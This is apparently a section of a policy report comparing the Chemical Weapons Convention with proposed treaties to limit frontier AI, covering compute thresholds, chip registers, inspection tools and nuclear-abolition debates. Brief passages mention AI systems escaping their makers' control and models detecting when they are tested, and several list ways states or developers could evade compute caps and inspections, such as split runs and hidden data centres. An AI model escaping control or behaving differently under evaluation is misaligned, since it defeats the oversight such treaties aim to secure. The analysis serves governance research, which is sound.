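The best-known warning about AI in chemistry came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company whose staff had to prepare a talk on misuse for an international security conference. The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those it predicts to be toxic. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how the researchers made it favor toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, the program listed 40,000 molecules that met the threshold for predicted toxicity, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). The list included VX and other known chemical warfare agents, as well as molecules that appeared to be new.

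The researchers called the result a "computational proof", but they did not make or test any of the molecules. The toxicity scores were predictions, some of which must be wrong, and a listed poison may be impossible to make in quantity, store or spread. The study also covered only the choice of agent, which comes before all four stages in the table at the start of this section. Choosing an agent has not been an obstacle for any state, since mustard dates from the First World War and still works.

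New molecules matter more for detection, because laboratories may not recognise them at first. AI could therefore make an attack slower to identify, although the general purpose criterion would still cover any new poison.

Software has improved greatly since 2022, and the OPCW has responded mainly by studying it. Morocco and the OPCW held a global conference on AI and the convention in Rabat in October 2024, and the expert group began work in January 2025, according to OPCW (2025). In its 2026 report, the group concludes that AI tools could reduce both the expertise and the time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It recommends regular monitoring of automated laboratories, contact with the companies that build them, and a set of warning signs to share with member states. In September 2026 China hosted a four-day workshop in Hangzhou on AI in chemical safety, where a vice-minister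 offered help to developing countries, according to People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026).

Governments are more worried than they were. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an acting US deputy assistant secretary, told a London conference that AI, automated chemistry and 3D printing are lowering the barriers to chemical weapons (Ministry of Defence, *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*). That is most plausible for a group like Aum, which lacked the experience to scale up. A state with a pharmaceutical industry already employs people who can do what the software does, so AI would probably save it less time. The state would still have to fill munitions, store them and train troops.

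AI could also speed up detection. The OPCW's experts suggest using it to digitise decades of declarations, find inconsistencies among them and study satellite images before a mission, with people checking the results. This would not find a site that leaves no trace in the data, but it could greatly speed up the trade comparisons that Scowcroft, the former national security adviser, recommended to the Senate in 1997. It is doubtful that the OPCW can afford the staff and computers while it is pausing operations for lack of cash. Detection also depends on national programmes, and Greg Koblentz reported in the online journal Lawfare in October 2026 that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

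## Why did states accept zero for chemical weapons when many reject it for nuclear ones?

A state with Iraq's experience could probably make mustard agent again before other governments could detect and stop it. Governments banned chemical weapons despite this risk, but many strategists consider the same risk a decisive objection to abolishing nuclear weapons, because the knowledge and industry would remain and former rivals could race to rebuild.

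### The race to rebuild

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, asked why anyone should expect a world with no nuclear weapons to be safer than a world with some. He was an American economist and Nobel laureate who had helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence. He compared having the bomb to Switzerland having an army. Switzerland doesn't really have one, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The important measure is how many weapons a government could produce, and how soon. The United States took about five years to build two, while India, which has already made some, might need a few weeks or less.

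No treaty could remove this "mobilization base". Schelling also doubted that inspectors could find hidden bomb material, since enough plutonium for a weapon would fit in his freezer. He thought a responsible government would keep some plutonium for an emergency and would have to assume that others were doing the same.

If a major war breaks out or looks likely, each former nuclear power expects the others to rebuild their arsenals and hurries to rebuild its own first. The first to finish can attack its enemy's laboratories and stores while it continues building, or threaten to attack unless the enemy lets in teams to dismantle them. Schelling allowed that the rivals might instead agree to return together to small, inspected arsenals, but he expected the urge to strike first to be stronger.

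Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, finds the same worry in the work of the strategist Herman Kahn, who feared in 1960 that if a disarmament agreement collapsed, the side with a lead might feel compelled to attack to prevent a new arms race. Kahn also argued that cheating matters more when arsenals are smaller. A dozen hidden warheads change little between rivals that own thousands each, but they are an overwhelming advantage if neither side is supposed to own any. A total ban therefore works only if almost nobody ever breaks it.

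The political scientist Charles Glaser, one of the few writers Schelling credited with questioning nuclear abolition, argued in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998) that abolition gains little while the major powers get on well, because their arsenals then pose little danger. If relations turned bad, he argued, they would want the weapons back, and a disarmed world would become dangerous when stability mattered most.

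Schelling probably overrated the safety of the nuclear-armed world he wanted to keep. He described relations among the recognised nuclear powers as quiet and saw no sign of an arms race between them. China's stockpile has since more than doubled, and Russia has made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine. These developments strengthen the case for abolition, but they do not make a race to rebuild nuclear weapons afterwards any safer.

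### Can a factory deter a factory?

The American journalist Jonathan Schell had already argued to the contrary in *The Abolition* (1984) that the ability to rebuild would keep a disarmed world stable, because any state that broke the ban would gain nothing once others rebuilt their arsenals. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation", he wrote in a passage quoted by Ford. Schell wanted the treaty to define how ready each state could be to rearm. He also suggested allowing defences against the small force that a cheating state might build in secret.

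The idea dates from 1946, when an American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed putting dangerous atomic plants under an international authority and spreading them among the major countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs.

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who generally thought nuclear weapons kept the peace, replied that only finished weapons can deter, not the factories that make them. He worried that an aggressor might seize a city before its victim could rebuild its weapons, then count on nobody fighting a nuclear war to get it back. Factories are also easier to destroy than missiles on submarines. Schell answered that states could disperse them, and others have proposed deep tunnels. But Ford points out that a state would have to protect everything it needs to rebuild an arsenal, including stores, assembly plants, delivery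 systems and communications, while an attacker would need to destroy only one of these.

The ability to build nuclear weapons gives a state some influence before it builds any. An article in War on the Rocks lists three conditions under which this influence is likely to work: the state can produce bomb material, it can reassure others that it is not arming, and the stakes are high enough to make its threat credible. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are well placed to meet them. The second condition fails in Schelling's scenario, because a government cannot reassure its rivals while rushing to rebuild.

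In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, first published in 2008, Perkovich and Acton (2009) dismiss the slogan that nuclear weapons "cannot be disinvented" because the same is true of the gas chambers and of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and states have banned both. But they expect former nuclear powers to insist on keeping some capacity to rebuild their weapons, at least for a time. They suggest that states discuss which forms of this capacity are least threatening, such as one that would take months to use instead of weeks. They also share Schelling's worry that a government might start rebuilding in a crisis to show resolve, and so set off a race.

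Perkovich and Acton's hardest condition concerns enforcement. Each of the eight nuclear-armed states they count (they exclude North Korea) would need to trust that others would enforce the ban in the case it feared most. The Security Council would probably have to authorise the action, and five of the eight hold vetoes there. Perkovich and Acton doubt that governments would accept automatic penalties, and conclude that the major powers would first have to reconcile many of their interests. Walker's *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* similarly assumes that nobody will negotiate such a nuclear treaty in a world as divided as it was during the Cold War. Glaser asks whether abolition would still be worth much once relations had improved that far.

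A Brookings (2012) paper proposes a middle course in which states would abolish nuclear weapons but agree on clear rules for when major powers could rearm after a violation. The rules might reassure governments, but they would also make it legal to start a race to rearm.

Schell's argument works best in peacetime, when a state considering breakout has time to weigh how others will respond. It does not answer Schelling's question about a government that is losing a war and could have the first few bombs. That problem did not arise for the chemical ban, because the first few tonnes of gas would not give a decisive advantage to the state that rearmed first.

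### What a head start is worth

If one of two rivals rebuilt its chemical weapons first, it could not use them to destroy the other's chemical plants, as a nuclear power could destroy a warhead factory. It also could not force a surrender within days, because enemy soldiers could put on masks and keep fighting. It would still have to make hundreds of tonnes of agent, fill munitions with it and deliver them, while its rival was catching up.

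The two kinds of weapon also differ in how much a state gains by secretly keeping a small share of its stock. One percent of Russia's declared chemical stockpile would have been about 400 tonnes, near the low end of estimates in American studies of the amount needed to seriously disrupt US forces' logistics. One percent of its roughly 5,500 nuclear warheads would be about 55, enough to destroy dozens of cities.

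Under the Geneva Protocol, many states had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. During the talks on the new treaty, the United States wanted to keep about 500 tons of agent until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. In May 1991 President Bush dropped that demand and also promised to give up chemical retaliation. Perkovich and Acton expect nuclear states to insist on keeping this kind of hedge.

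Enforcement of the chemical ban also depends on the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Perkovich and Acton see that veto as a barrier to nuclear abolition. All five permanent members joined the chemical ban anyway. They could tolerate weak enforcement because cheating by another state would not have threatened their survival.

### Protected and unprotected victims

The usual explanation is that gas does little against prepared troops. Gas killed about 1 percent of the roughly nine million soldiers who died in the First World War. Masks, suits and decontamination have improved since then, but wearing protective gear exhausts and slows soldiers, so even the threat of gas has some value.

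The Iran–Iraq war is the strongest evidence against the explanation that states gave up chemical weapons because they had little military value. Iraq believed its gas had affected the war's outcome. In March 1988 it also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians in a day or so. Assad's forces gassed Syrian towns that had little protection, and in Ukraine Russia reportedly uses tear gas to drive soldiers into the open. In each case the attacker gained something it might not have gained as easily with explosives alone.

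Gas is most useful to a government fighting people who cannot protect themselves from it. During the Cold War, the states with the largest stockpiles were preparing to fight each other's well-equipped armies, so they lost little by giving it up. Iraq and Syria had more to lose, and neither gave it up voluntarily.

### Other weapons in reserve

States may also have accepted the ban because they had other ways to deter a chemical attack. In 1996 the American defence secretary, William Perry, told senators that the United States would answer such an attack with overwhelming force and did not need chemical weapons to do so. The Gulf War of 1991 gives his argument some support. Iraq did not fire its chemical weapons at the coalition, and Iraqi officials later said they had feared nuclear retaliation, though the speed of the coalition's advance may have mattered as much.

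The eight states that declared stockpiles to the OPCW fit this explanation fairly well.

| State | Other protection, or reason for giving up the weapons |
|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear arsenal and the strongest conventional forces |
| Russia | Nuclear arsenal |
| India | Nuclear capability, tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| South Korea (unconfirmed) | American nuclear guarantee |
| Albania | Small stock left over from the communist government |
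| Libya | Deal in 2003 to end its isolation |
| Iraq | Only remnants left after the war of 1991 |
| Syria | Threat of American air strikes in 2013 |

Among the states that accepted the ban, none freely gave up chemical weapons that it regarded as its main protection against a stronger enemy. South Korea's decision to disarm is the most striking, because North Korea was thought to hold thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. The American security guarantee probably made that threat tolerable.

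Iran fits this pattern less well. It had no nuclear weapons, had suffered the worst gas attacks since the First World War, and had started a chemical weapons programme late in its war with Iraq. It still joined the convention in 1997. By then United Nations inspectors had destroyed much of Iraq's arsenal, which reduced the risk, but Iran's decision suggests it had other motives too. The United States, however, accuses Iran of breaking the convention.

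A state that gave up its nuclear weapons would have no stronger weapon to fall back on. Ford notes that a country afraid of a neighbour's conventional forces might prefer a world of nuclear arsenals to permanent weakness, so its rivals' ability to rebuild their arsenals would hardly deter it from breaking a ban. Pakistan and North Korea are obvious examples. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that leaders of nuclear states expect that disarming alone would ruin them politically, and fear that a rival might try to remove their governments.

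### Old and costly weapons

By the 1980s much of the American stockpile was ageing, and some munitions were leaking. In 1985, more than seven years before the convention opened for signature, Congress ordered the Army to destroy most of it. The United States would probably have destroyed those weapons even without inspectors.

But Congress was also letting the Army replace its old shells. From 1987 the United States produced binary shells, which are safer to store because they mix two less toxic ingredients in flight. Ageing explains why the Army wanted to get rid of the old shells, but not why it gave up the new ones. Nuclear warheads age too, and the United States is spending heavily to renew its nuclear arsenal.

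Cost did not make disarmament attractive either, since destroying the American stockpile was far more expensive than the Army had expected. The weapons' age and cost probably made it easier for generals to accept the ban, without giving governments much reason to adopt it permanently.

### A taboo

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price offered a moral explanation. He argued that neither cruelty nor military uselessness explains why states single out gas, since high explosives and flamethrowers also kill horribly, and armies have rarely given up a weapon just because the enemy could defend against it. He traced the taboo partly to the Hague conference of 1899, where states agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas before any army had a working one. Gas was therefore already a separate category by the time armies could use it. In the 1920s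 the chemical industry exaggerated the destructive power of gas to win government support, which made the public fear it more.

The taboo on chemical weapons did not always restrain leaders. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany and called moral objections absurd. They advised against it on military grounds, including the risk of retaliation. In the 1980s foreign governments responded weakly to Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran, and several kept supporting Iraq.

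A moral rule against using a weapon does not make states disarm, as the growth of chemical arsenals under the Geneva Protocol showed. There is also a taboo against using nuclear weapons. In 2009 Schelling counted about eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, and he credited the taboo with part of that restraint. No nuclear state took the taboo as a reason to give up its weapons, because they deter without being fired. Chemical weapons deter less, so a rule that makes them hard to use removes more of their value.

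The taboo may do more to keep the ban in place than it did to bring it about. No government campaigns to regain the right to possess chemical weapons. A minister who proposed rebuilding a chemical arsenal would have to defend a weapon that people associate with Halabja and Ghouta, probably to generals who do not want it.

### The ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, so it helps separate the effect of inspection from other reasons states accept a ban. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when officials considered them unreliable and had nuclear weapons for deterrence. More than 180 states have joined the convention, and most have probably never wanted such weapons.

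The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official texts of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it expanded its biological weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts then visited some of the institutes and saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

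Some scholars have cited the biological treaty as a hopeful model for nuclear abolition because it bans weapons that many countries could make. Ford rejects the comparison, arguing that nuclear states would not disarm on an unverified promise. The Soviet case supports him. The Soviet government violated the treaty despite the moral rule and its own signature, because it saw a use for the weapons and apparently believed that the United States was also cheating.

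Inspectors might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme. Biological agents are harder to track than chemical ones because a laboratory can grow a large batch from a tiny sample, so comparing purchases with output reveals little. The Soviet leadership also had unusual control over its scientists and territory. Negotiators worked on an inspection system for biological weapons from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets at risk.

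### What inspection added

States seem to have accepted the chemical ban more because cheating would gain them little than because of inspection. The permanent members of the Security Council joined despite weak enforcement, and the United States gave up its hedge before anyone had tested the inspectors on a secret programme. The states that most wanted chemical weapons joined late under pressure, broke the rules or stayed outside.

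South Africa's nuclear disarmament supports the same conclusion. Perkovich and Acton call it the only country to have eliminated a home-made nuclear arsenal. It dismantled six bombs around 1990, as the Cold War ended and the nearby war in Angola wound down, and the government told the public only in 1993. International inspectors checked the dismantlement only after it was done.

Inspection mattered more to how the ban worked than to why states accepted it. It showed Russia and the United States that the other was destroying its stockpile. It also helped foreign governments justify paying for Russia's destruction plants, since they could see what their money had helped destroy. Without inspection, Russia might have kept a large arsenal in reserve, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

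Inspection probably also reduced the scale of cheating. The Soviet Biopreparat program ran on an industrial scale for well over a decade, while the known violations by members of the chemical convention have involved leftover stocks, small laboratories and commercial chemicals. Even Syria, the worst violator, lost most of its stockpile, though it declared one only under threat of air strikes. No government with a strong use for gas has yet given it up because of inspections.

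## Could frontier AI be defined, declared and inspected in the same way?

Researchers who propose the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for frontier AI draw on its inspections, declarations and institutions, but write much less about why states were willing to give up chemical weapons. Most treat the convention as one model among several, and many give more space to the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

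In *Governing dual-use technologies*, an early paper on this question, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security agreements and concluded that an AI agreement would need inspectors, which the chemical treaty has and the biological one lacks. They noted that the OPCW reserves Executive Council seats for countries with advanced chemical industries and rewards members with help in peaceful chemistry. They also claimed that the power to conduct challenge inspections had been crucial to the convention's effectiveness, which is hard to accept because no state has ever requested one.

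*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sees the closest parallel in the convention's tracking of precursors. An AI model is hard to inspect, but training a powerful one takes a great deal of compute, or processing power. The paper therefore proposes tracking advanced chips as the convention tracks the ingredients of nerve agents, with a worldwide chip register, production quotas, declarations of data centres and challenge inspections. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. The paper says that the OPCW's checks make a secret chemical programme difficult to maintain, although Syria maintained one for a decade after joining the convention.

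The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley has published a full draft treaty. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap the size of training runs, restrict research and monitor most of the world's AI chips. The United States and China would lead an Executive Council. A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), cites the chemical convention as a precedent for interviewing staff, demanding records and inspecting at short notice.

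*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that grew out of an April 2026 workshop, proposes a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. But its main tool would be continuous monitoring, an approach taken from the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests. The essay's study of 33 treaties found that multilateral ones used inspectors from an institution about 47 percent of the time, against 5 percent for treaties between two states. A treaty with nearly two hundred members needs such an institution because its governments cannot all inspect one another.

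### What exactly would be illegal?

The general purpose criterion bans a chemical according to what its holder intends to do with it. A similar rule for AI could cover misuse, such as using a model to design a poison. A treaty could also forbid states from holding AI systems for certain kinds of attack.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues object that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. But sarin is easy to classify, and the criterion also works for phosgene, which has both civilian and weapons uses.

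The purpose test does not protect against the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues, which is that a sufficiently capable system could escape its makers' control, whatever they intended. A company that trained such a system to cure cancer would pass the test because its purpose was peaceful. Phosgene in a plastics factory becomes a weapon when somebody diverts it, but on this view the AI system becomes dangerous once its makers succeed in building it. Governments that worry mainly about misuse could therefore keep a purpose test, while those that fear loss of control need to ban the system itself, whatever its purpose.

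| What the treaty bans | What it would miss | How inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| A use, such as designing weapons | A system that escapes its maker's control | Logs and searches, mostly after the event |
| A capability, such as automating AI research | Abilities that tests fail to bring out | Tests on a finished model |
| Training runs above a certain size | Better methods that need less compute | Counting chips and operations |
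| Research that would make AI more capable | Work by small or secret groups | Interviews, code review, whistleblowers |

A ban on capabilities would address the danger most directly, but there is no reliable test for them. OPCW inspectors can identify sarin with instruments that any trained chemist can check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors also rely on physical measurements, but that no generally accepted method can detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. Scher adds that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Developers can also run these tests only on a model that already exists, and by then somebody could copy it.

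The draft treaty therefore bans large training runs, and bans research as a backstop. The research ban partly fills the role of the general purpose criterion, because it would cover a dangerous new method that used little compute. It goes further than the convention, though, which forbids only work on weapons and does not restrict chemical knowledge. Scher leaves open which research the ban should cover. A court would find it much harder to judge where an idea in computer science will lead than what someone meant to do with a drum of solvent.

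The chemical ban is also permanent, while most proposed AI limits are meant to be temporary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found no earlier arms control or environmental treaty that stated the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He suggests a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. The parties would then have to agree on what counts as safe as well as what is dangerous, so this part of the definition, like almost every other, is harder for AI than for chemistry.

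### Operations in place of tonnes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It serves the same function as tonnage in the chemical convention, and in some ways works better. A single unit applies to every model, whereas the convention needs different thresholds for different groups of chemicals. Developers can also estimate training compute before training starts.

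There is little agreement on where to set the threshold. Those in the proposals and laws below, most of them from the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Who chose it |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | Treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil |
| 10^22 | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | Proposal by Bilge |
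| 10^24 | Proposal by Trager and others; Scher and colleagues, for an outright ban |
| 10^25 | Proposal by PauseAI; EU AI Act, for extra duties |
| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023, for reporting (revoked in 2025); Californian bill SB 1047 (vetoed) |

The lowest figures would be very restrictive. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, so the draft treaty would forbid training equivalent models in the same way.

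A tonne of mustard agent does as much harm now as it did in 1997, but the same number of training operations produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls to a third each year. If the cap at signing is C, a training run at that cap t years later would produce a model as capable as one trained with C × 3^t operations at signing. To keep the same limit on ability, the parties would have to lower the cap to C / 3^t. The largest group of chips that an owner may keep unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate. The draft sets that limit at 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025.

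| Years after signing | Work done by a run at the 10^24 cap, in FLOP at signing | Cap that would hold ability steady (FLOP) | Unmonitored chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

By the third year, inspectors would have to track single chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. The research ban is meant to slow this progress. Scher guesses that it would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of its former rate, the conditions in the three-year row would take thirty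 years to arrive, but nobody knows whether progress is proportional to effort.

Lawmakers also face pressure to raise thresholds. Developers keep using more compute, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models covers more and more ordinary ones. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports two reasonable complaints about the EU's threshold of 10^25: one group of researchers wants to raise it to 10^26, and another critic calls it obsolete because cheap models already perform so well below it.

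Developers can also get round a threshold without breaking it:

- They can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays under the line.
- They can improve an existing model with extra training, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute.
- They can let a finished model spend more compute on each answer, which no training threshold counts.
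- They can split a run among several cloud companies. An analysis by the research organisation RAND worked out that the developers of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have hidden it as 58 runs of 10^22.

Just as the chemical treaty requires national totals, an AI treaty could require totals for each developer across all its suppliers, though the suppliers would have to share customer data.

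The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom Ansari cites, argues that the link between compute and risk is so uncertain that fixed thresholds will probably fail. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that compute is only a proxy, and propose that experts revise the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. The EU can already change its threshold without a full vote in parliament. Speed matters because the first change to the chemical schedules took almost twenty months. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to about a sixth in that time.

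Hooker's objection is more serious for the draft treaty than for the EU's law. The EU uses compute to decide who owes extra duties, much as the convention uses tonnage to decide who must declare, so an outdated threshold mainly means that regulators miss some information. Because the draft treaty uses compute to decide what is illegal, an outdated threshold would allow the models it is supposed to stop. Training compute is at least as easy to declare as tonnes of solvent, but it is much less suitable for defining what is banned.

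### Counting chips

Chips are the strongest argument for the analogy. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips at 14 nanometres or below, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel worked at the leading edge, whereas there are chemical plants on every continent. Chips would also be easier to track than drums of thiodiglycol, which look alike. Factories could number each chip, and a register could record every sale until the chip was scrapped.

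Chips have disadvantages too. Factories make millions of them a year, they are small enough to smuggle, and they emit no radiation for border guards to detect. Millions were in use before any register existed. Scher and colleagues insist on finding these older chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Rivals would dispute the first inventory of chips, as they disputed Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons.

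A data centre could keep accounts much like the ink factory's:

operations the chips could have performed = training + answering users + other work + idle time

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so a site with 10,000 of them running at half speed on average would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. A secret run at the draft treaty's 10^24 cap would need less than 8 percent of that, or less than 1 percent at a site with 100,000 chips. To detect it, inspectors would need a much more precise account of the site's computation than its electricity bill could give.

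Electricity use is less helpful than its supporters suggest, because it would make frontier training runs easy to see but wouldn't expose a run just above the draft treaty's cap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating a site's computing operations from its power use and looking for hidden sites by the heat they give off. That could work for the largest data centres. But training BLOOM, at more than half the cap, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, roughly what 125 American homes use, and newer chips need less for the same training.

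### How ready are the tools?

Ansari rated 20 kinds of hardware control by how close engineers are to having them. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, not test results. The table covers the controls that matter most for inspection.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | How many chips are there and how they are connected | Usable now | Labour-intensive, and no continuous view |
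| Power and heat monitoring | That a large computing site exists | Usable now, roughly | Cannot tell AI training from climate modelling |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the owner cooperates | Nobody has tested it properly against deliberate disguise |
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | Near-term | Depends on tracing existing chips |
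| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | A determined owner might relay the signals |
| Checks on training records | That a declared run happened as described | Needs research | Shows nothing about undeclared runs |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | The owner can tamper with a chip he holds |

The classifying software correctly identified training 95 percent of the time across ten types of model, which is a good result, but it was obtained under cooperative conditions. A government that wanted to cheat an inspection would teach its staff to disguise one kind of work as another.

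Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Using several servers narrows the area. The estimated cost is under a million dollars over several years, which makes this one of the cheapest tools available.

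Checks on training records work more like an audit. During a run, the developer regularly saves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and records which data it used between saves. An inspector picks some of these segments, repeats the calculation from the save at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next save. The odds of catching a fake are the same as for dummy shells in a declared bunker. Sampling also has the same limit here, because it can't reveal a run that the developer never recorded.

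A meter on the chip would narrow that gap by counting the chip's operations. H100s already have counters for this, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not for use against a dishonest owner. A study that Ansari cites estimates that chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure versions, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. He also warns that chip production may spread beyond today's few makers by some point between 2032 and 2036, which leaves little time.

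The chemical negotiators had an easier task because chemical analysis, seals and company accounts all existed before 1992, and American firms had tried out full inspections. Governments negotiating over AI today would have to rely on tools that nobody has used against an uncooperative state, or wait until those tools are ready. Defenders reply that a verification system need not be perfect. Mauricio Baker, who has compared AI with nuclear arms control, expects that preparation would reduce the problems to a level inspectors have handled before. Ansari similarly argues that governments should aim for chips that show signs of tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than expect tamper-proof chips.

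The best chemical precedent for a large data centre may be the weapons destruction plant, where inspectors could stay for as long as the work went on. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips at first. That would be impractical at thousands of chemical factories, but it might be manageable at a few hundred large computing sites. Once the inspection tools work, the largest declared AI sites could therefore become easier to inspect than the chemical industry.

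Some proposals go beyond inspection and would make chips depend on a licence that governments renew regularly. If the licence lapsed, the chips would slow down or stop. The OPCW has no comparable power to switch off a chemical plant. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist such a power over chips, since at present it would lie mainly with the United States.

### The data centre nobody declares

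Secret sites are the hardest problem here, as they were in Syria. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide a data centre, including building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, and placing it inside a power station, where its electricity use would be hard to notice. A state could plausibly use these methods, but a large secret site would still need thousands of chips that should appear on the register.

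Small sites would be harder to find. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. The draft treaty lets anyone own sixteen H100s without monitoring. Running at half speed, these would pass its 10^22 monitoring threshold in about two weeks, reach 10^23 in five months and reach the 10^24 ban in about four years. Informers would be more likely than inspectors to expose a group with so few chips.

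Developers might also link small clusters together. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, across continents over ordinary internet connections. In INTELLECT-1, one such project, the machines needed to exchange results only once every 38 minutes. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and considers it unrealistic to control, because that would mean controlling all large-scale computing. The trend toward distributed training supports his view, but it is unclear whether scattered machines can keep up with the frontier. As long as they can't, monitoring large clusters under a treaty would catch the most capable models.

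Researchers may be easier to find than small computing clusters. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, track who hires them, and protect and reward whistleblowers. Insiders' accounts exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and former weapons scientists helped inspectors in Syria after 2024. This advantage will shrink as AI systems take over more of the research, because a program cannot defect or report violations out of conscience.

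Both the draft treaty and the compute plan include challenge inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can have up to 120 hours before inspectors enter, and in that time racks of chips would be as hard to remove unseen as a chemical reactor. But a government could wipe the records within hours, or have somebody carry a model out on a few disks. Unless the chips kept their own logs, inspectors might find a large computing hall but no proof of what it had been used for.

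Andersson Sundén and colleagues make the most useful suggestion for reviving the challenge inspection, which is to let unusual readings from power grids, chip sales or cloud services trigger one automatically. No government would then have to accuse another or reveal its intelligence, which are the main reasons states have never used the chemical version. The rate of false alarms would have to be acceptable, because governments would soon stop letting inspectors in if the system sent them to weather centres every month. Ansari found no published study that measures this rate for power readings.

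### Secrets that inspectors could carry away

Managed access works at the ink factory because inspectors can check the quantity of solvent without learning the recipe. At an AI company, inspectors often can't examine the evidence without seeing the company's secrets. To check that a training run used no forbidden method, somebody has to read the code, which may contain the company's most valuable ideas. Scher notes that such ideas are often small pieces of knowledge, so an inspector could remember one even if his computer were wiped before he left.

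A leak from an AI inspection would also do more damage than one from a chemical inspection. A stolen ink recipe hurts one company, but stolen weights give the thief a finished AI model that he can copy freely. A frontier model's files can run to terabytes, which may make theft easier to notice, but a badly protected inspection could still spread the technology that the treaty restricts.

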